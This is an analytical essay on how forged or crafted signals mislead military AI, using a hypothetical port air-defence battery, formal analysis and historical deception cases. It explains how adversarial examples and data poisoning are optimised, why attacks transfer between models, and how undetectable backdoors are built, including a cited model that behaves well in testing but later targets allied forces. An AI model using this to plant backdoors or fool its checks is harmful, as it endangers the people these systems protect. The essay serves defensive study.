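# How Crafted Signals That Look Legitimate Can Mislead Military AI

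## The systems, the signals and the human checks

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, pick out vehicles and aircraft in sensor data, rank targets and, increasingly, help draft plans. All of these systems depend on outside inputs such as radar echoes, satellite timing signals, messages, photographs and stored records. An adversary can exploit this dependence without breaking into the systems by using crafted signals, which are inputs designed so that a machine or a person will mistake them for genuine orders, sensor readings or data. A crafted signal can cause an AI-enabled system to act too soon or without a real human decision.

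Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences are greater. Once an alliance's commanders rely on these systems, interference with data can impair its ability to see, decide and act. The study drew on interviews, a closed workshop and scenario writing, so this conclusion is expert judgement rather than a test result. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, put more weight on novelty and argue that the most advanced AI models fail in ways unlike ordinary software defects. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because attackers can use familiar routes into a system and still cause new kinds of failure.

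### From signal to action

In a hypothetical case, a battery of interceptor missiles guards a port, and the only thing flying nearby is a friendly transport aircraft. An adversary transmits a signal that the battery's radar registers as the echo of a low, fast object coming in from the sea.

The radar receiver accepts the signal and builds a track from it, a moving point with a position, speed and height. Recognition software compares the track with patterns it learned in training and labels it a cruise missile, with 94 per cent confidence. Decision-support software puts the track at the top of a list, works out which launcher can reach it and recommends firing within 25 seconds. An officer looks at the label, the percentage and the countdown, and approves. The launcher fires, and the interceptor's own seeker finds the transport aircraft.

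A signal passes through a receiver to a model, which produces a recommendation for a human to check before action is taken, and detail is lost along the way. The receiver handles the raw signal, including any small oddities, and the model handles a track. The officer, who has the authority to stop the launch, sees only a label and a number, and so has the least contact with the forged signal. Real displays can offer more. In a worked example by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts see a confidence level for each target, the sources behind it and an estimate of harm to civilians. This helps if the analysts have time to read it and the adversary has not also compromised the listed sources.

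Parts of the path from sensor to strike already run automatically. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe how the Maven Smart System, a US military platform for data analysis and targeting, sends target information and fire orders directly to artillery units' command software once a human has approved them. They count the end of manual re-entry as a gain because retyping is slow and causes errors. Retyping could also have given someone a chance to notice something odd, however. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the whole software chain, from sensor feeds to the decision to strike, as a weapon system in its own right.

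### Where a crafted signal gets in

An adversary can reach this chain through live sensor and navigation signals, through orders and other text, and through the data that a model learns from or looks up.

Live signals are the most direct route for misleading a military AI system. They include radar, camera and sound data, as well as satellite navigation (GNSS), in which a receiver works out its position from timed signals sent by satellites such as GPS or Galileo. Spoofing means sending a counterfeit signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. Jamming means drowning a signal in noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable. Jamming is easier for a crew to notice because the receiver goes blank, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps delivering positions or tracks in the usual format. An adversary can also alter the scene itself, for instance by putting a pattern on a vehicle's roof so that a trained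 model misreads the image. An input changed on purpose to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. Even when a crew suspects trouble, Kunertova warns, the complexity of AI-enabled systems makes interference hard to tell from malfunction.

Text gives an attacker many possible ways to mislead a decision-support system. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, such a system takes in orders, briefings, planning documents and intelligence reports along with its sensor data, and may add military chat, social media and commercial data feeds. At the port, a forged message cancelling the transport aircraft's flight would have some of the same effect as the false echo, because the battery would no longer expect a friendly aircraft. If a language model reads the text, it is also exposed to prompt injection, in which the model treats words planted in the text as an instruction.

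Data poisoning happens earlier, when an adversary corrupts the data that a model learns from or consults so that its later outputs are wrong. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, stresses that the user may never see the original manipulation, only its effects in a search result or a recommendation. One type is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a model that behaves normally in testing and then targets allied forces. If someone had corrupted the port battery's training examples a year earlier, the adversary might not have needed a false echo on the day.

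Checking where a signal came from solves only part of this problem. A signal is authentic if it comes from the source it names, and true if its content matches the world. Authentication, usually a cryptographic check, establishes that a message came from the holder of a given key and that nobody altered it on the way. Suppose the port's radar signs every track it sends to the command post. The false track on the officer's screen is still authentic, because the radar did send it. A signal can also be true without being authentic, as when a counterfeit satellite signal gives a receiver its correct position.

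### Four kinds of system

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that "military AI" covers so many different systems that an objection to one may not apply to another. Crafted signals can affect at least four kinds of system, and militaries were using some version of each by late 2026.

Self-navigating drones have the fewest steps between receiving a signal and acting on it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, select and strike a target without an operator. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio link. Some analysts believe that Turkish-made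 Kargu-2 drones acted fully autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this. When a drone navigates by satellite or camera with nobody watching, a false reading can directly change its course. False satellite signals have already diverted drones in current wars.

Recognition software detects and classifies objects, and is sometimes built into a weapon. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and aims guns at them automatically. In the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems could already fire on incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves when operators switched that mode on. They used expert systems, an earlier form of AI. In other systems, the recognition model is one component among many. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation,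 a Palantir software product that gathers data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship identification signals and social media posts. Image models then look for vehicles and structures, while language software searches the text.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a person who decides. The best-documented example is Maven, also from Palantir. Officials say it had 20,000 active users in 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco; Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).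 Ukraine uses a similar system called Delta, and Israel uses Gospel and Lavender. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) also lists Russia and China as adopters, and mentions reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

Language-model agents, which use a text-generating model to plan and carry out a series of steps, are the newest of these systems and the hardest to describe precisely. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote in March 2026 that Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's model, and that the US military was using it in the Iran campaign to speed up target analysis, generate other intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios. By then the US government had blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins,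 2026) cites reports that the military has since relied more on OpenAI's models and has struggled to remove Claude from critical systems. These accounts describe language models used for analysis and planning, not an agent that issues fire orders by itself. However, the company Scale AI already promotes "agentic warfare", in which agents would plan and execute multi-step actions.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on US preparations for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed only two months before.

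### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and may intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop and engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, operators can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human action, so the human is out of the loop.

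The same hardware can fall under more than one category of human control. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

If the port officer is in the loop, a crafted signal has to lead the officer to approve firing. If the officer is on the loop and the battery fires when the countdown ends, the signal only has to avoid an objection for 25 seconds. The version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons that the Department of Defense replaced in 2023 allowed this second arrangement in some cases. Human-supervised weapons could select and engage targets, other than people, in the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. The rule makes sense because a person may be too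 slow to stop a salvo of missiles, but an adversary who can fake a saturation attack can fake the condition under which the rule relaxes human control. The same version also guarded against an adversary cutting the link to the operator, by barring a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from choosing new targets if it lost communications.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes as a myth the common belief that US policy always requires a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's updated *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms that the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition, and does not cover decision-support systems.

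### Haste, and action outside oversight

Haste means acting on less evidence than the rules are meant to require, however long the decision takes. Suppose the port's rules require two independent signs of hostility before a launch: a threatening track and a failure to answer an identification query. A battery that fires on the track alone is hasty even after a long wait, but firing four seconds after both signs appear is not hasty, even if the launch later turns out to have been wrong.

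A crafted signal may satisfy the letter of a rule but not its intent. For example, if the rules accept a match between two displays and both draw on the same deceived radar, the officer counts one piece of evidence as two. Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into a single estimate, likewise protects only to the extent that an adversary cannot mislead the sensors together.

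Human oversight is a person's real ability to understand, approve, stop or correct what a system does. A system can act outside that oversight in two ways. It can act without required approval or before a supervisor has any chance to intervene, or it can act on approval that is only nominal, as when someone presses a button without being able to judge or change what the system does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways place the problem earlier, in how the system frames the choice before a human formally authorises the use of force. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, also makes approval more likely to be nominal.

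Nominal approval is much harder to observe than missing approval, because the log records the same button press whether or not the officer examined the evidence. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, which is roughly 340 a day, or about one every four minutes around the clock. This rate does not show how long officers considered each target, because many teams work in parallel and staff may have prepared some targets long before. Staffing figures are perhaps more informative. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that one Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. Fewer people now stand between the data and the strike, but these figures do not show whether the 20 check more or less carefully than the 2,000 did.

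Many successful deceptions involve neither failure. An officer with ample time, full access to the data and two independent sensors may still be fooled by a very good decoy. The deception succeeds, but the officer has made a real decision based on the evidence the rules called for.

The false echo at the port leads to a launch only if the receiver accepts it, the software misreads it, the system recommends firing and the officer agrees. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the whole sequence would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. Most studies test only one step. Experiments on classifiers typically feed the altered image straight into the model, and experiments on operators typically supply the machine's advice ready-made. Multiplying the results of separate studies can overstate or understate the risk. An image that fools a model in the laboratory may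 not fool it when captured by a real camera in bad weather. But a signal that earns a high confidence score may also make the officer readier to agree, and an experiment that stops at the classifier cannot measure that effect.

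## Formal analysis: why a signal can pass every check and still mislead

Whether a crafted signal gets from the port's radar to a launch depends partly on what each check along the way can establish. Mathematics can show this fairly exactly for several of the checks.

### What a valid signature establishes

Authentication mostly relies on two cryptographic tools. With a message authentication code, the sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver repeats the computation to see whether the tags match. With a digital signature, the signer condenses the message into a short digest and signs the digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies the approved signature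 methods for sensitive unclassified information in US federal agencies.

Changing one digit of a grid reference would make either check fail, and an adversary without the key has practically no chance of forging a new order. But passing a check shows only that the key was used on that exact string of bits. The officer at the port needs to know who used the key and whether what the message says about the world is true.

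First, the adversary may have the key. NIST warns that security depends on keeping private keys secret, and that a product's conformity with the standard does not make the overall system secure. If forty units share one key for message authentication codes, an adversary who captures a single radio can impersonate any of them, whereas a stolen private key can forge only its owner's signature. The receiver must also know whose key it is, because anyone can generate a working pair of keys and, in NIST's example, sign a message as the President of the United States. Certificates address this by having a trusted authority vouch for the link between a key and its owner, but the receiver must then trust that authority.

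A signature also does not show when the message was sent. Suppose the port battery received a genuine order during a raid last month to fire on any unidentified aircraft. An adversary who recorded the order could transmit it again today, and the signature would still be valid because nobody has altered the message. Engineers guard against such replays by including a counter, a time stamp or a one-off challenge in the signed content. NIST covered timeliness in a separate recommendation, which it proposed to withdraw in April 2025, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page. Checking a time stamp depends on the receiver's clock being accurate, and a spoofer could attack that clock if it takes its time from satellite navigation.

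Even when keys are safe and messages are fresh, better cryptography cannot help with the port radar's signed but false track, or with an honest sender who is wrong. If the watch officer on an allied ship misreads a display and reports a missile in good faith, the error occurs before the report is signed, so the signature is as valid as on any other report.

Many civil broadcasts, including aircraft position reports, ship identification signals and the ordinary civil GPS signal, carry no cryptographic proof of origin, although Europe's Galileo satellites now let receivers authenticate their navigation data. Military software such as Palantir's MetaConstellation still uses some of these unauthenticated broadcasts.

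### Errors as an optimisation problem

Cryptographers can often prove that forging a signature would require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the widely used learning algorithms lack the formal security proofs that some cryptography has, and that most defences are used because they appear to work. The field does have a standard way of stating the attacker's problem.

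Take a trained model f, an input x such as an image, and its correct label y. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model. An attacker who wants an adversarial example leaves the model alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) set ε at 8/255 in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, so no pixel value could change by more than 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks one particular wrong answer, such as "cruise missile", rather than any error.

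A toy model shows why such small changes can be enough. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds up the results, and reports a missile if the total score is above zero. Random noise of 0.03 per pixel mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can choose whether to raise or lower each pixel by 0.03 so that all 10,000 changes move the score in the same direction. The score then moves by 3, a hundred times as far. Real networks are more complex, but they often respond to small changes in their input somewhat as this model does.

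The limit ε is a proxy for the requirement that a person notice nothing, and it suits military uses poorly. Nobody at the port compares the false echo with an original, so the adversary has no reason to keep the change small. The adversary does face limits that the formula omits, because the signal has to survive distance, weather and the receiver's processing. The textbook problem also usually assumes that the attacker knows the model fully, which NIST calls a very strong assumption. Researchers adopt it mainly to test defences against the worst case.

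Data poisoning has a similar statement with one more layer, because the attacker has to allow for the victim's training. In the version that *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, gives, the attacker picks a set of poisoned examples P to add to the clean training data D:

maximise L(V, w*) over P, where w* is the set of weights that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training, which produces the weights w*. In the outer problem, the attacker tries to make a model with those weights perform badly on untainted data V. If the attacker instead wants one specific error and otherwise normal behaviour, the outer problem becomes minimising the loss on the attacker's chosen wrong answer, so both problems are minimisations (*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, 2025).

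This problem is usually too hard to solve exactly. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) reports that even when the attacker only flips labels, finding the best flips is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), while random flips can do far less damage. This difficulty protects defenders only modestly, since an attacker can succeed without the best possible poison. A backdoor is more demanding in another way, because the attacker has to influence the training data and later present the trigger to the finished model. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that needs control at both stages.

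### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversary will rarely have a copy of the port battery's recognition model, so it usually builds or downloads a substitute, crafts an input to fool the substitute, and hopes that the same input also fools the target.

This can work mainly because models trained for the same task on similar data end up computing similar functions. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove that in the extreme case, where two networks give the same output for every input, any altered input that fools one must fool the other, however differently they work inside. This does not hold for changes made to a network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes between input and output. When the second network's representation is a randomly rotated copy of the first's, the expected strength of a transferred internal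 attack shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. By their formula, a representation with 4,096 dimensions would leave only about 1 per cent of the original effect. An outsider at the port can alter only inputs, which is unfortunately the kind of attack that transfers. Models that combine vision and language are a partial exception. Earlier researchers had found that image attacks on these models did not transfer, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because an image acts on the language part of the model more like an internal change than like ordinary input.

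Real models are similar but not identical, and how much they share strongly affects whether an attack made on one works on another. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of faked face images, varying the architecture, the earlier training and the data, and tested attacks made on each detector against all the others. Under one attack method, sharing the exact architecture raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. Under the other, sharing the earlier training raised it by 21 points. On average, attacks from another detector succeeded only 7 or 20 per cent of the time, depending on the method. But when the researchers took the best available attack for each image, leaving out sources with the target's exact architecture or its complete set of fake training images, the figure rose to 64 per cent. That figure applies to an attacker who can try many versions and keep whichever works.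 An adversary with one chance to deceive the port's radar would probably have a success rate closer to the averages.

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) noted that adversaries can study the leading models because there are few of them and many are public. Adapting a public model to military images also changes only a small part of the network. They recommended building several different models for the same task. This makes sense, but the models may still fail together unless they are also trained on different data.

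Researchers have not settled on one explanation of transfer. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several competing explanations and conflicting findings on one of them. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites an earlier finding that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will fool an unseen model. This uncertainty hampers both attackers and defenders, since neither can be sure whether a given attack will succeed.

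### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no practical test before deployment can reveal that a model has been tampered with. The attacker is the company that trains the model. The company keeps a secret key and delivers a classifier that performs well. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input so that the classifier assigns whatever label the company chooses. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one.

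They give two kinds of construction, which differ in how much the inspector can see. For an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers, the attacker builds a signature check into the model. The model treats part of each input as a possible digital signature on the rest, and if the signature is valid, it gives the attacker's chosen answer instead of its normal one. Only the keyholder can produce a valid signature, so the inspector could test inputs for years without finding one that triggers the backdoor. Seeing some inputs that trigger it does not help anyone make new ones. This works for any model, and the proof needs only the assumption that one-way functions (easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) exist, which most of modern cryptography also depends on. However, someone who examines the model's internals might well find the signature check, because this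 construction doesn't try to hide it.

The stronger result holds even when the inspector has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and then fixed, so that training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the training procedure but rigs the draw, so the weights look random but contain a pattern that the key exploits. Finding the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard and use as the basis for much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A variant for another type of network relies on the assumed hardness of a statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis. Goldwasser and colleagues call this stronger result a proof of concept.

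This backdoor has weaknesses. Triggering it means adding the key to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after can work out the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice version an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the backdoor provides. The method is also restricted to one layer, while modern recognition models have many. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor in a general model can be hidden from a full inspection. Other researchers have extended the idea to arbitrary networks with a technique for scrambling programs, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the technique as still impractical.

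Bogdanov and colleagues have since designed a backdoor for networks that are closer to realistic ones. It works in deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random compression of the input, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a range. The tampered and untampered models are then so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would give an inspector little help in telling them apart. This backdoor also has a different effect, letting the keyholder make the model treat two very different inputs as almost the same, which could help hide a real missile.

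All of these attackers control the training or its random numbers. An adversary who only adds bad examples to a data set is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor that enters only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot be hidden in this way. If training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agree with the theorem. But the defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, which typically come from deliberate attack exercises or from analysis after an incident. If an enemy is saving a trigger for the first day of a war, the military it targets may have no such examples.

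*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The defender runs the model on several random inputs that are mathematically related to the suspicious one, rather than on the suspicious input itself, and combines the outputs. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs is then unlikely to change the result. The proof requires the correct outputs to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as an approximately linear one, and it is far from clear that the difference between a missile's echo and an aircraft's follows such a rule.

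### Three reports or one

The analysis so far has covered whether one component accepts a false input, but the officer at the port needs to know how likely an attack is, given everything on the screen. Bayes' rule gives the odds of an attack by multiplying the odds before any report arrives by the likelihood ratio of each report. That ratio is the probability of the report if an attack is under way, divided by its probability if not.

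Suppose the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000, and each sensor report is 20 times more likely if there is an attack than if there isn't. One report raises the odds to 20 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, which gives 8,000 to 10,000, or about 44 per cent. If one counterfeit source feeds all three sensors, their reports count as one and the probability is still about 0.2 per cent, though the display may look the same.

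In practice, the officer will not know whether the reports are independent, and even a small suspicion that they are not can greatly lower the probability of an attack. Suppose each sensor reports a missile 80 per cent of the time in a real attack and 4 per cent of the time otherwise, which keeps the ratio at 20. Suppose also that, when there is no attack, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an adversary is feeding all three sensors a false missile. Three independent false alarms would occur together only about 6 times in 100,000, so if there is no attack, three reports are far more likely to come from the adversary than from chance errors. The probability of an attack after three reports therefore falls from 44 per cent to less than 5. Adding more sensors that the adversary can deceive in the same way barely helps. However many agree, the probability cannot exceed about 9 per cent, because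 the prior odds of an attack are only a tenth of the odds of a counterfeit.

The 94 per cent confidence on the officer's screen is also easy to misread. If missiles made up half of the training examples and the model's percentages were accurate for that mixture, 94 per cent would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 16. At prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the probability of attack would then be below 0.2 per cent. The percentage summarises past data, and an adversary who has studied the model can produce high-confidence echoes at will.

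### Haste and the cost of waiting

Judging whether a battery has acted hastily requires a measure of how much evidence is enough. One such measure is the sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios as reports come in, acts if the product rises above an upper threshold, stands down if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise waits for another report. The upper threshold is approximately (1 − β)/α, where α is the tolerated rate of false alarms and β is the tolerated rate of missed attacks.

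With β at 5 per cent and α at 1 per cent, the threshold is 0.95/0.01 = 95. One report with a ratio of 20 falls short, but two such reports multiply to 400 and pass. Raising α, the tolerated false-alarm rate, to 10 per cent lowers the threshold to 9.5, so a single report is enough. The table applies both settings to the port's figures.

| Independent reports | Combined ratio | Passes 95? | Passes 9.5? | Probability of attack |
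|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | No | Yes | 0.2% |
| 2 | 400 | Yes | Yes | 3.8% |
| 3 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes | 44% |
| 4 | 160,000 | Yes | Yes | 94% |

A crafted signal can exploit a hasty battery, whether it is hasty because its commanders have quietly lowered the threshold or because its software counts one deceived source several times and so meets a strict threshold only on paper.

The last column shows that an attack is still very unlikely after two reports, even though two reports satisfy the test's 1 per cent false-alarm limit. This is because α is the false-alarm rate for occasions without an attack, and there are 10,000 of those for every attack. A battery that fired after two reports would make about 25 mistaken launches for each justified one. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a commander considers a missed missile 10 times as bad as a mistaken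 launch, firing makes sense once the odds of attack exceed 1 to 10, which takes three reports. If a miss is 100 times as bad, two reports are enough, and at 1,000 times, one is enough. A low threshold can therefore be rational, and it may well be the right choice for a crowded port with no other defence.

Waiting is also dangerous if the attack is real. With independent reports of the same kind, no test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average than Wald's, but Wald's test has no deadline. If each report takes 10 seconds, the port's 25-second countdown allows only two, so a commander who wanted three must either fire on too little evidence or risk losing the ship at the quay. Feldman and colleagues observe that the pressure to trust an early-warning alert and respond is powerful, and the short countdown adds to it. The countdown is calculated from the track's speed and distance,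 so an adversary who controls the false track also controls how long the officer has to doubt it. The battery cannot ignore short deadlines, because a genuine low, fast missile would leave just as little time.

These results hold only if their assumptions do, and theory cannot establish how often that is the case in the field. The prior odds, the ratio of 20 and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a counterfeit are illustrations. A real battery would need records of how its sensors fail together, and peacetime records may be a poor guide to an opponent who changes methods once war begins. The assumption that attackers solve optimisation problems is also doubtful. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without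 optimisation. The sample excludes any attack that fooled the detector outright, so more sophisticated methods could have escaped notice.

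## Case histories: forged orders, false tracks and decoys

Military history, like the fraud detector study, probably misses the deceptions that worked best. The public usually learns of a deception because the deceiver talks about it after the war, an archive opens, or the trick fails in plain view. If the victim still believes the deception, nobody reports it, and few people hear of a forged order that a radio operator quietly ignored.

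The public record can greatly understate how often deception works. Suppose adversaries attempt 100 deceptions and 20 work. If half the failures become public but only a tenth of the successes do, the record will contain 40 failures and 2 successes, which implies a success rate below 5 per cent instead of the true 20. Some veterans and companies that sell decoys bias the record the other way by publicising successes. Case histories therefore cannot be used to estimate success rates, but they can show that a kind of deception has worked at least once outside a laboratory, what people did as a result, and which check exposed it. The best-documented cases also predate modern machine learning, so they are better evidence about people and procedures than about trained models.

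### Operation Corona

In 1943 German night fighter pilots depended on ground controllers to tell them by voice radio where to find British bombers. The Royal Air Force imitated the controllers. According to Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret*, German speakers at RAF Kingsdown in Kent read out misleading instructions, and two powerful stations elsewhere in England transmitted them strongly enough to pass for real ones. Many of the speakers were Jewish refugees from Germany. Secret WW2 Learning Network's *Claire's story* explains that they had no foreign accent, so they could send fighters away from the bombers or tell them to land at once. The law of war generally permits such ruses.

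The operation began on the night of 22 October 1943, during a raid on Kassel. The German controllers discovered it very quickly because they could hear the impostor on their own frequency. *Chronology of World War II*, which draws on Bomber Command's official history, recounts that one controller began swearing vigorously and the British voice remarked, "The Englishman is now swearing." In the usual telling, the German shouted back that he, not the Englishman, was swearing. A pilot listening in the dark had only the two German-speaking voices to go by in deciding which was the real controller.

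It is unclear how many pilots obeyed the false orders. The British still lost 43 bombers in the raid on Kassel, and because the RAF also sent a diversionary force to Frankfurt that night, nobody can isolate the effect of the orders. The RAF valued the method enough to use it on every raid from 3 November, although according to Rugby Radio Station's account, the number of aircrew it saved will never be known.

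The Luftwaffe responded by replacing its male controllers with women. The British then put German-speaking women on the air. A voice of the expected sex and accent is a very weak form of authentication, because an adversary can copy it as soon as they hear it. The impostors could also do damage without fooling anyone, because a night fighter pilot who knew that some orders were false might hesitate over genuine ones when he had little time to act.

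### Igloo White

A generation later, North Vietnamese troops tried to deceive a network of sensors and computers that the US Air Force used to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the web of roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes the system. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 battery-powered sensors, most of which picked up sounds or ground vibrations. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful IBM computers of the day matched each one to a place on the map. Analysts estimated where a convoy was heading, and strike aircraft might arrive within five minutes. People still ordered the attacks, but they relied on information that machines had collected and processed.

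North Vietnamese troops imitated their own traffic by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to set off a chemical sensor that detected sweat and urine. They may also have played recordings of truck engines. Wind, thunder and frogs were already setting off the seismic sensors, so a few extra false alarms would not have looked strange.

The effects of the false alarms are much harder to establish. An Air Force general told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could not locate individual trucks, so aircraft bombed the whole zone where the trucks were thought to be. They could bomb an empty stretch of road just as they would a full one, and crews flying over jungle at night often could not tell the difference afterwards. The Air Force reported 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the 1970–71 dry season. Senate staff pointed out that this was far more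 than the US embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the pilots' claims by 75 per cent. The historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported. Even if the sceptics were right, inflated claims are not a measure of spoofing, because pilots overestimate damage even when the enemy is not deceiving them.

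*A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) calls the project "at best, mildly successful" and "easily spoofed". The first judgement is defensible, but the second goes further than the magazine's history, which records North Vietnamese attempts to trigger false reports without recording how often they worked. In the network's most embarrassing failure, North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam in 1972 after travelling the length of the trail undetected. An Air Force analyst who investigated blamed roads without sensors, so this failure doesn't settle whether the network was easy to spoof.

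Crews on the relay aircraft could listen to the microphones directly, which gave them a chance to catch false alarms. They might recognise, for example, that a "truck" was a buffalo. The operators watching screens in Thailand could not hear the sound and, much like the officer at the port, had only a processed alarm to judge by.

### False alarms without an adversary

Some of the most closely studied false pictures were accidental. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated such a strike, and the simulation had somehow reached the live warning display. Many accounts, including one from the Union of Concerned Scientists, blame a technician who loaded a training tape.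 The archive considers this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced.

The same picture appeared at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces and at the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president. The test data stayed on the live system for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and NORAD took eight minutes from their appearance to decide with confidence that no attack was under way. It settled the question by looking beyond the faulty display to the warning satellites, which showed no missiles.

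Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, told the best-known story about these alarms. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at 3 a.m. and told that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, when a failing computer chip worth 46 cents caused another false alarm. In the June 1980 alarm, bomber crews started their engines before commanders saw that the sensors were detecting nothing unusual.

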